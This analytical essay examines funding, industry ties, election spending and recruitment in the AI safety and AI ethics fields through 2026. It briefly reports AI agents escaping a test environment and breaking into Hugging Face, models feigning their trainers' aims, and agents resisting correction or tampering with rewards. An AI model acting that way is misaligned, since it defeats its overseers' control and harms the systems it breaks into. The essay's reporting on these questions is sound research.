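Different search terms produce a different picture of the field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 to read and classify.

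The papers were sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of the labels in its data are wrong. Other groups covered attacks on models, robots that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error, and systems that nobody can monitor properly. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included papers about existential risk from AI and about agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Most researchers in the collection were trying to make existing machine-learning methods more dependable.

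Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than its association with extinction suggests. Their method partly guarantees this result. "Robust" is an ordinary statistical word, so searching for it brings in work by people who study noisy data and may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They also leave out the forums and include arXiv papers only if the citation search found them, which excludes many of the places where people discuss existential risk. They acknowledge both omissions. They count every paper equally, whether it directed the work of a large laboratory or hardly anyone read it.

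The review still shows that people working on "AI safety" in the wider sense of making AI safer have published a large body of work that does not depend on any view about superintelligence. It is not evidence that the AI safety school has broad concerns, because most of the work may have come from outside that school. The argument is also an example of what Gieryn called boundary work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a definition that includes more researchers, partly because they think people who doubt the existential risk might otherwise resist all safety measures.

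Counts of safety papers are a poor measure of how fast concern about extinction has spread. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of papers had grown since 2016, which they attribute partly to the rise of deep learning. A company that puts neural networks into cars needs research on robustness whether or not its engineers worry about extinction. A better measure would count only the papers that give existential risk as a reason for the work, though some authors might mention it because funders like it.

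### Who studies AI's effects on society

The AI ethics school wants people outside computer science to help decide what AI research is for. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko tested whether this is happening by examining 101,919 arXiv papers from 2014 to 2024 in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025). They trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems. They then classified each author by the subjects of their earlier publications.

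Teams that included a social scientist or humanities scholar, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, paid the most attention to society. About 35 per cent of their papers centred on a social question, compared with 8 per cent of papers by computer scientists alone. But these teams' share of all sentences about society fell from 25.7 per cent in 2014 to 3.8 per cent in 2024, while the share written by teams of computer scientists rose from 49.0 to 71.2 per cent.

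This could be a success for AI ethics. Conferences such as NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the social impact of their work, and concerns once raised by a few outsiders became part of ordinary computer science. The school would then have changed the research agenda, even though its members did not get most of the resulting work. Markus and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also suggest that AI researchers have moved from basic methods to applications, which would produce the same trend without any influence from AI ethics. The definition of social concern used in their program is broad enough to include medical imaging and translation.

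Some of the decline may also come from how the study classified people. A sociologist who has spent ten years publishing in computer science venues may look like a computer scientist in the records. Markus and colleagues mention that this could happen in computational social science, which combines the two fields. Social scientists who write about AI also often publish in their own journals instead of on arXiv, so the study shows that their share of the technical literature is shrinking, not that they are writing less.

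Even so, it matters who does the work. A computer scientist may treat discrimination by a policing program as an error rate to reduce, while a sociologist may ask whether the police should use the program at all. If computer scientists increasingly write about society without colleagues from fields like sociology, the subject can become more popular while the questions that first drew people to AI ethics become rarer. The study does not measure this, because its software detects only whether a sentence is about society, not what position the author takes.

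### Company money and company staff

Most of the researchers in these databases work in a field that depends heavily on companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* was an early attempt to measure how far this dependence extends to people who study the ethics of AI. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They checked who had received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, and who had ever worked for one or received funding from one for their graduate education. The table gives the results for professors whose history they could find.

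| Professors | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The comparison with other professors is more informative than the striking 97 per cent figure. Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general. Companies were paying for AI research of all kinds, and there is no sign in these figures that they singled out ethicists. The sample is small and comes from four elite universities, and one paper on the subject was enough to count someone as working on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla could not tell whether another 16 ethics professors had company funding, because those professors had not published enough information.

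By then, companies had become a large presence in the most influential machine-learning research. Among the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19. Of the later papers, 79 per cent had an author from a company, company funding or both.

Counting only acknowledged company funding gives a much smaller number. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for company funders. They found them in 11 per cent of papers in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. This method misses many industry ties, since a Google employee, for example, has little reason to list a salary as funding. The study also covers all papers instead of only the famous ones. Figures for "industry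 influence" are hard to interpret unless it is clear whether they count funding, jobs or both.

Company-funded papers also attract more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 per cent of those published from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with no funding. The funding may have improved the research or helped publicise it, but companies may also have picked researchers who were already doing well.

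Companies also take part in conferences by sponsoring them. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, examined 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 168 of them. The share of conferences with a company sponsor rose from under half to over 70 per cent in the late 2000s. Sponsorship then grew much heavier in a few fields. One computer vision conference in 2017 had more than 100 corporate sponsors, while conferences on the theory of computation saw no significant growth. Fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80 per cent of the sponsorships.

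The dispute over FAccT's sponsors was therefore about a practice that is ordinary in computer science but more awkward for a conference that criticises its sponsors. Wang counted sponsorships rather than dollars, and did not test whether they changed what researchers presented. More prestigious conferences tended to have stronger sponsorship, but this may be because companies prefer to advertise and recruit where the best researchers go. To look for an effect on research, someone could check whether the subjects of accepted papers changed after a major sponsor arrived or left, and compare the result with a similar conference whose sponsors stayed the same.

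### Ties and conclusions

"Gender Shades" and "Stochastic Parrots" would both count as company-tied papers in most of these studies, because Timnit Gebru worked on the first while at Microsoft and the second while at Google. Company ties can bring pressure, as they did for Gebru at Google, but industry employees helped write these two papers, which are among the best-known criticisms of the industry.

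To show that a tie changed a conclusion, a researcher needs some idea of what the author would have concluded without it. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this about their own evidence in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*. They think it is very hard to tell capture from a mutually beneficial collaboration without proof of intent, which usually comes out only in court, or a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Researchers could compare people who narrowly won a company grant with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have had similar opinions beforehand, so a difference that appeared later would probably be due to the money.

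Abdalla and Abdalla named their project after a tobacco company operation called Whitecoat, and the tobacco case shows what such proof looks like. American cigarette makers set up a council in 1954 to pay for independent research on smoking and health. By 1986 it reported spending more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Internal documents from lawsuits in the 1990s showed that lawyers had often chosen the projects and would refuse any that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of tobacco. Much of this research was good. The council influenced science by choosing which questions to fund, and did not need researchers to change their conclusions.

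Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies have done this deliberately, and they had no comparable documents. They argue that the incentive would have its effect even if no company planned it, because professors who need grants will propose projects they expect a company to like. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) similarly assumes that companies mostly affect which subjects researchers choose, and adds that authors do not disclose their conflicts of interest often enough.

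Research on social media offers some evidence that industry ties affect which subjects researchers study. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the papers on social media in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and most of these ties went undisclosed. Research with ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. Companies would want this pattern, because those effects are the hardest to blame on users. It could also arise because researchers who already preferred other subjects were more willing to work with companies.

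Researchers can also depend on companies for the models they study, and counts of grants and jobs don't measure this. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from a 2022 language-processing conference and found that 87 used a model that somebody else had already trained, nearly always at a company. An academic who refuses all company money may still have to study whatever models companies choose to release. This gives companies some power over every school of thought. A safety researcher studying whether a model will deceive its users and an ethics researcher studying whether it discriminates may both need the same company's permission to look inside it.

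## What grant, company and election records show

Researchers choose which funders to acknowledge in their papers. Grant lists, company filings and election reports are more complete because they come from the people who paid or received the money, but each has gaps. American charities must report the grants they make but can keep their own donors' names private. Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a non-profit that gives to a super PAC usually doesn't have to name its own donors. Private companies don't have to say how much they spend on safety research.

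### How money reaches each school

The AI safety school gets most of its outside money from a few rich donors. AI ethics researchers depend more on university salaries and on foundations that also support education, the arts and civil rights. The salaries are not recorded as AI ethics money in any grant list. In October 2025 ten of these foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, culture, employment and security. That is about $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone awarded for AI safety in 2025. Some of it will go to schools and arts organisations whose staff would not identify with any school of thought about AI.

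Accelerationists get much of their money from venture capital firms, whose partners can also spend their profits on politics. Proponents of the normal-technology view rely on ordinary academic funding.

Governments have funded both safety and ethics research, sometimes with private partners. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each promised up to $10 million for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the NSF joined Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) in a programme of about $20 million on the safety of machine-learning systems. That year Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

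AI companies also employ many safety researchers, but outsiders can't easily quantify this. Anthropic says much of its work for the public benefit, including safety and interpretability research, will stay inside the company, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Some of that work also improves the company's products, so safety spending would be hard to separate from the rest even in honest accounts.

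Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. That is about 760 times the roughly $525 million that the biggest philanthropic funders of AI safety awarded that year. Safety donors can't match the companies on computing power or pay, but AI safety is a small field, and they can decide who works in it full time.

### The safety school's donors

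Coefficient Giving has donated about $7 billion since it began, much of it for global health and farm animals. In 2025 it listed 226 grants for AI safety and related work, worth about $400 million, out of roughly $1 billion for all causes.

Coefficient's recent grants are much larger than those that built the field. In November 2025 it awarded $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad, as well as models that pretend to share their trainers' aims. In July 2026 Coefficient promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to develop more rigorous ways of making advanced AI safe. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Coefficient gave Resolution its answer six weeks after their first conversation.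 It is Resolution's only funder so far, and $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which awarded about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so he funds campaigners for regulation as well as researchers.

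In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter, received tokens of a joke cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute valued the gift in its accounts at about $665 million, more than all the large funders' AI safety awards in 2025 combined.

### Adding up the money

Critics of the safety school have used figures like these to argue that it looks broader than it is. According to Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate advanced AI or halt it. She argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count in 2025, these donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. David Sacks, then the White House's AI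 adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of this network with a total of $2.879 billion. She added together past grants, transfers between organisations, recommendations to donors and projections of future giving, but left out about $868 million. This makes the total too large in some ways and too small in others, so it does not measure how much the school has received.

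Grant totals can count the same dollar twice when one funder gives to another. If a donor gives $10 million to a grantmaker, which passes $8 million on to researchers, the field has gained $10 million, but the two grants add up to $18 million. The safety school has many such funding chains. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

Longview Philanthropy, one of the field's larger sources of money, mostly advises rich people where to give. Its recommendations lead to grants only when donors follow them, and a donor may also report the same grant.

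Projections make the biggest difference. The table compares what five funders awarded or directed to AI safety in 2025 with rough estimates, made during 2026, of what they would give that year. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and the OpenAI Foundation is the charity that controls OpenAI.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
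| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Total | $525m | $1,730m |

The two columns add up to about $2.26 billion. The 2025 awards alone come to $525 million, or $465 million without Longview, whose donors may have reported the same grants. Researchers had received less than even the lower figure by the end of the year, because funders often list a grant in full when they make it and pay it over several years. Such a list would include all of Resolution's $52 million in conditional money, though Coefficient may never pay it.

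Some of the 2026 money has since arrived, but the estimates for that year are uncertain. Longview's estimate comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. Coefficient's looks too high. Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, and The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that was for global health charities. A billion dollars for AI safety would leave little or nothing for farm animals or scientific research.

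Weiss-Blatt's main point holds even with a smaller total. Coefficient made about three-quarters of the 2025 awards in the table, so a legislator who hears from 20 safety groups with the same main donor should not treat them as 20 independent opinions. But it doesn't follow that donors manufactured public distrust, as Sacks concludes. He would need evidence that the groups they fund changed people's minds. Some of the largest grants could hardly have done so, since Redwood and Resolution spend their money on technical research that most voters have never heard of.

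### Donations that depend on AI shares

Much of the new money for AI safety may come from the companies whose systems safety researchers test. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion between them to give away. Giving away 10 per cent of that each year would come to $37 billion a year. Berger rounded this up to about $40 billion and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

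Most of this wealth is in shares, so yearly giving equals the value of the shares times the fraction their owners give away. If the shares lost half their value, the $370 billion would become $185 billion, and 10 per cent of that is $18.5 billion. If the owners also grew cautious and gave away only 5 per cent, the total would be $9.25 billion, a quarter of the original estimate. Ransohoff's own optimistic case of nearly $100 billion a year would require the shares to double in value and their owners to give away about 13.5 per cent.

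Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A month earlier the company had promised 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the November price, to a new public benefit fund. Adding this to Ransohoff's $370 billion figure from May, which predates the promise, gives $445 billion, or $44.5 billion a year at the same payout rate. Her figures for the founders and employees also need recalculating at the new price. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Olson adds that Anthropic matched some early employees' donations at three to one, and that about half its staff take part in donation matching.

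Little of this money may go to the safety school. Anthropic has suggested that the new fund could help workers who lose out because of AI, and says it will not spend the fund's shares on lobbying or politics. Employees may prefer to pay for malaria nets. But if 5 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year. If the shares lost half their value, it would be $925 million, still well above what the five funders in the table awarded in 2025. Such a fall would most endanger organisations that had hired staff and rented computers on the assumption that the larger sum would continue.

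The Next Web goes further, arguing that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when the case for scrutiny grew stronger. That depends on why the shares fell. After a serious accident, the money would shrink as the need grew. But if investors sold because AI had proved less useful than they expected, there would be less to scrutinise. Donors can also protect their grantees by selling shares while the price is high, since a foundation that had already moved into government bonds would lose nothing in the crash.

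An evaluator whose main donor owns a large stake in Anthropic might hesitate to publish a result that could hurt its share price, even if the donor never mentioned it. Selling the stake would ease this problem too. Most of Coefficient's grants so far have come from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because Facebook's owner, Meta, also develops AI.

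### Who should pay for outside scrutiny

Redwood's grant had an unexpected benefit. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Redwood, which a private philanthropist funds, therefore helped carry out the closest thing to an independent audit of the company's worst accident.

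Berger defends this arrangement in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026). He says organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, but these have had trouble keeping staff. He expects philanthropy to pay for expertise until regulators are ready, and some of the people it trains may later work for those regulators.

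He has a good case on timing. Nobody could have assembled such a team in the days after the break-in, and OpenAI's own staff would have been investigating their employer. But his argument justifies philanthropy only as a temporary measure, and it gives little guidance on how to choose the evaluators or what they should disclose. If donors keep paying for the work, governments may feel less pressure to do it themselves.

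Berger also rejects the idea that his organisation is the "Anthropic Foundation". He says Coefficient has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others do, and that it compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues. But Coefficient's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, and many of the employees whose donations it hopes to attract own Anthropic shares. Berger may well keep these interests out of grant decisions, but outsiders would have to rely on his word.

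Tallinn's position is more awkward. He led Anthropic's first investment round and is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating method. The newsletter accepts that three downgrades count against the suspicion that the ratings are simply lenient, but objects that SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of interest. It compares SaferAI to an institute that tests a drug with money from one of the drug company's early investors. The objection seems right, because a reader can't tell from a published rating whether it would have been harsher without the tie. Other fields require disclosure for this reason, whether or not anyone suspects bias.

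### Spending on the 2026 elections

The AI ethics and normal-technology schools have no election networks comparable to those of the accelerationists and the safety school. Some of the ethics school's main donors are charitable foundations, such as Ford, which can't legally fund American election campaigns.

Leading the Future, the accelerationists' network, says it has raised much more money than its filings show. According to NOTUS, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, puts the main committee's receipts for that period at $50.3 million. Nearly all of that came in equal shares from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg and Anna Brockman. The larger figure includes non-profits that do not have to report to the FEC, so it may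 be accurate, but outsiders can't check it. By the end of March 2026 the main committee had recorded $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), while two weeks later the network was claiming more than $140 million.

The most useful measure is independent expenditure, money spent for or against a candidate without consulting the candidate's campaign. Super PACs must report each such payment. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the reported total at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half supported Republicans, 28 per cent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 per cent ($8.2 million) opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI.

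Public First, the main network on the other side, spent between $13 million and $15 million to support Bores, according to different estimates. Leading the Future spent more than a fifth of its money to defeat Bores, a supporter of regulation. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

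After that, both networks held back. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed FEC records and found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money can't change the result but may win goodwill from someone who will vote on AI laws. The most it spent on a close race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

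Public First works through one super PAC for each party. By 1 December 2026 the Democratic one had spent $18.5 million on independent expenditures and the Republican one $7.9 million, according to Transformer's page *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Their combined $26.4 million is about 70 per cent of what Leading the Future spent.

On a wider count, the safety side spent more. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, compared with Leading the Future's $28.4 million. The $48 million includes donations from AI researchers and spending by newer groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which opposes some candidates whom Leading the Future supports. There doesn't seem to be a matching total for the other side that includes accelerationists' personal donations to candidates, so the two figures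 are not a fair comparison, though they do show that both sides had substantial funding.

Both sides hide some of their donors. Leading the Future has an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its backers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. But the main super PAC's donors are public, and four people supplied nearly all its money.

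Public First's two party committees disclose less about where their money came from. By the end of September they had raised $29.1 million, about four-fifths of it from Public First Action, a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out the irony of raising money this way while demanding openness from AI companies. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic gave more in July and barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That condition has limited force, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

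The researcher Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Donations to Public First's bipartisan super PAC partly support this. Of the $3.9 million Transformer lists from named individuals, about 81 per cent came from people at Anthropic, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. These donors may sincerely fear AI and also own shares in a company that might gain from stricter rules.

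But company rivalry can't explain everything. The same list includes $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and a small donation from someone at OpenAI. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff objected. Both networks also support some safeguards, especially for children, and Leading the Future spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill to require off-switches for dangerous AI systems.

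Leading the Future may also have strengthened its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began making AI-related donations because of how much money the network was raising. He feared that it would silence candidates, as he thought cryptocurrency money had done in 2024. Public First was started months after Leading the Future to counter it. So some of the safety school's election money came from people who already held its views and gave in response to a rival's fundraising.

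### Was the call for a slowdown coordinated?

In the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel helped to found, Wang (2026) gives a different account of how the safety school organised. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and used the Hugging Face break-in, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to gain influence.

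Part of the evidence is timing. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require off-switches, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a new version of another AI bill. Employees of the leading laboratories published their letter on 28 July. Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's sources of campaign donations and first among Obernolte's.

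Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, joined the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had donated to Public First's Democratic super PAC. Encode's supporters include Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

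These links are real, and the letter was coordinated in the ordinary sense that somebody had to write it and collect the signatures. It openly credited the two non-profits. Wang's claim is more interesting if it means that donors created the demand for a slowdown, or that the organisers planned to exploit a crisis before there was one.

Shared funding is poor evidence for either version, because people who already agreed would also be expected to share funders. Donors look for people who share their concerns, and those people apply to donors who are likely to fund them. A few years later they all have the same names on their websites, whether or not anyone gave an instruction. Hedley had joined the forum a decade before the letter, when most academics still considered AI safety a fringe subject. The Future Fund closed in 2022, and Hedley went to work at Longview in 2024, so that grant is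 weak evidence of his motives. Adler made his donation in April, three months before the break-in, which suggests he already wanted more regulation.

The donations to the congressmen also have a simple explanation. Lieu and Obernolte had led a House task force on AI in 2024, so a company with an interest in AI law would have reason to support both of them, and either might have had a bill ready. American law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so when a company is listed as a donor, the money came from its employees and its political committee. Lieu could hardly have written his bill in two days, so someone had probably prepared for an incident like this. That doesn't mean anyone staged it, since safety researchers had predicted such an accident for years and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

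Competition between laboratories could also explain the letter, without any influence from donors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that might all prefer to slow down, but any that did so alone would be overtaken by its rivals. Employees who see this problem will want the government to restrain every company at once, and the break-in gave them all the same reason to say so that week. By then more than 1,200 people had signed, many of them from competing companies. The laboratories paid their salaries, and OpenAI's president was funding the other side's election campaign.

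None of this rules out a plan. People who already agree can also conspire, perhaps more easily than strangers. Better evidence would be messages or drafts from before 21 July that set out how to use the next incident, or a grant that required the recipient to campaign for a slowdown. Election filings provide evidence this direct for Leading the Future, which sent $5 million each to its Democratic and Republican affiliates on 15 December 2025. The transfers show that the three were working together, without any need to infer it from their donors.

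## What the records of recruitment programmes show

Donors to the safety school also pay to find and train new members, which insiders call field-building. They have put at least $70 million into such programmes, according to Laura Thomas-Walters in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Organisers know who applied, whom they accepted and often where those people ended up, so their records, unlike grant lists and election filings, could help to show whether the programmes persuade people or select those who already agree.

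### From the student group to the fellowship

A recruit might begin in a university reading group. Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024, supports these groups with advice, workshops and mentoring. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI safety university group support* describes an $886,285 grant for this work. Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme in which beginners spend three months on a project with an experienced mentor. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, though Kairos had only three employees that January. Thomas-Walters points out that Kairos later raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. Kairos has not published a comparison of similar universities with and without a group, which would be the natural test of Frickel and Gross's idea that local settings produce recruits.

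The next step is often an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, whose courses take 25 to 40 hours, has more than 10,000 alumni and advertises that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on.

The organisers of the 2022 alignment course received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent £440 per student. They later looked up the participants online and surveyed them. Only 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, but about two years later 123 were, or 36 per cent of those offered places.

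About 20 of the 105 newcomers had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers credited the course with bringing them into the field. The other 85 already hoped to enter it, and the organisers think the course got them there sooner. The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,200 for each graduate now in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 is cheap if the course is why they came, but some might have become interested anyway because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Tracking the 108 applicants who got no place could have given some idea of how many.

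Someone who has finished a course may ask 80,000 Hours for career advice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, its advisers reviewed over 20,000 applications by hand and held over 6,000 calls, and the organisation used that experience to design an automated first screen. Its videos reach far more people, and one about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours (2025) reviewed its work.

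80,000 Hours also surveyed 91 employers about its job board, and its *Half-year update* reports roughly 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates but brought in more weak ones than the year before. Most of these employers would have hired somebody anyway, so 181 placements do not mean 181 extra workers. 80,000 Hours has come closer to measuring extra hires for its headhunting service, where it identified 15 cases in which employers hired a candidate they "weren't otherwise exploring".

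The most competitive stage is a research fellowship. The best known is MATS, which began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Coefficient Giving first gave them a grant in 2019, for $250,000, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Fellows now work with a mentor for 12 weeks. MATS gives each a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and pays for housing, meals and travel.

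MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. If all 126 accepted, their stipends and computing alone would cost about $3.4 million.

MATS says that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field. Christopher Clay examined 647 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found a similar share still in AI safety. About one in nine had gone on to another fellowship. He judged by eye who was still in the field, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

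MATS's 80 per cent and the BlueDot course's 36 per cent don't show that MATS is better at turning people into safety researchers. The course accepted three-quarters of its applicants, while MATS accepts about one in 18, and many of those it accepts already have research experience. When MATS asked its fellows in the winter of 2023–24 what they might have done without the programme, 24 per cent said they might have researched alignment on their own.

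The next step after a fellowship is a grant or a job. About 80 per cent of the MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, which funds them for another six months. Other funders support individuals directly, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one that gives between $5,000 and $200,000. guneyulasturker, who wanted to build a similar field around the welfare of AI systems, applied for money to found an organisation but got a grant to change careers instead. They later found work through what they called "semi-random networking".

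A fellowship can help its fellows find jobs even if it teaches them nothing. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV helps one candidate beat another, but it enlarges the field of AI safety only if the employer would otherwise have hired nobody or the losing candidate finds other work in the field.

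### How fast the workforce has grown

According to one estimate, the number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy from 100 to 500. The 2025 figures come from a list of organisations and estimates of their relevant staff, taken mostly from their websites.

Part of the growth may come from a more complete count. About 675 of the workers counted in 2025 were at organisations that already existed in 2022. Either those organisations grew by nearly 70 per cent in three years or the earlier count of 400 missed many people.

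The list also overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 technical staff and once with 40. Also included are 15 people at the AI Now Institute, where Shazeda Ahmed worked, though the institute is a critic of the technology industry and few of those people would say they belong to the AI safety school. The list gives 10 staff to a Berkeley research centre where one member counted about 18, and it leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the name. The field has grown, but the total of 1,100 could easily be wrong by a few hundred.

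There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026. The growth from 400 to 1,100 was about 40 per cent a year, and another year at that rate would bring the total to roughly 1,500. BlueDot refers on its website to "a few thousand people" working to make AI go well, which may be a broader category.

The number of trainees is growing much faster. Weronika Żurek, whom Thomas-Walters cites, expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships during 2026. For 80 per cent of them to stay, the field would need at least 1,600 new places in a year, more than its whole estimated workforce in 2025. Some of these fellows are part-time students, and some attend more than one programme. Even so, they are unlikely to match the employment rates of earlier, smaller cohorts.

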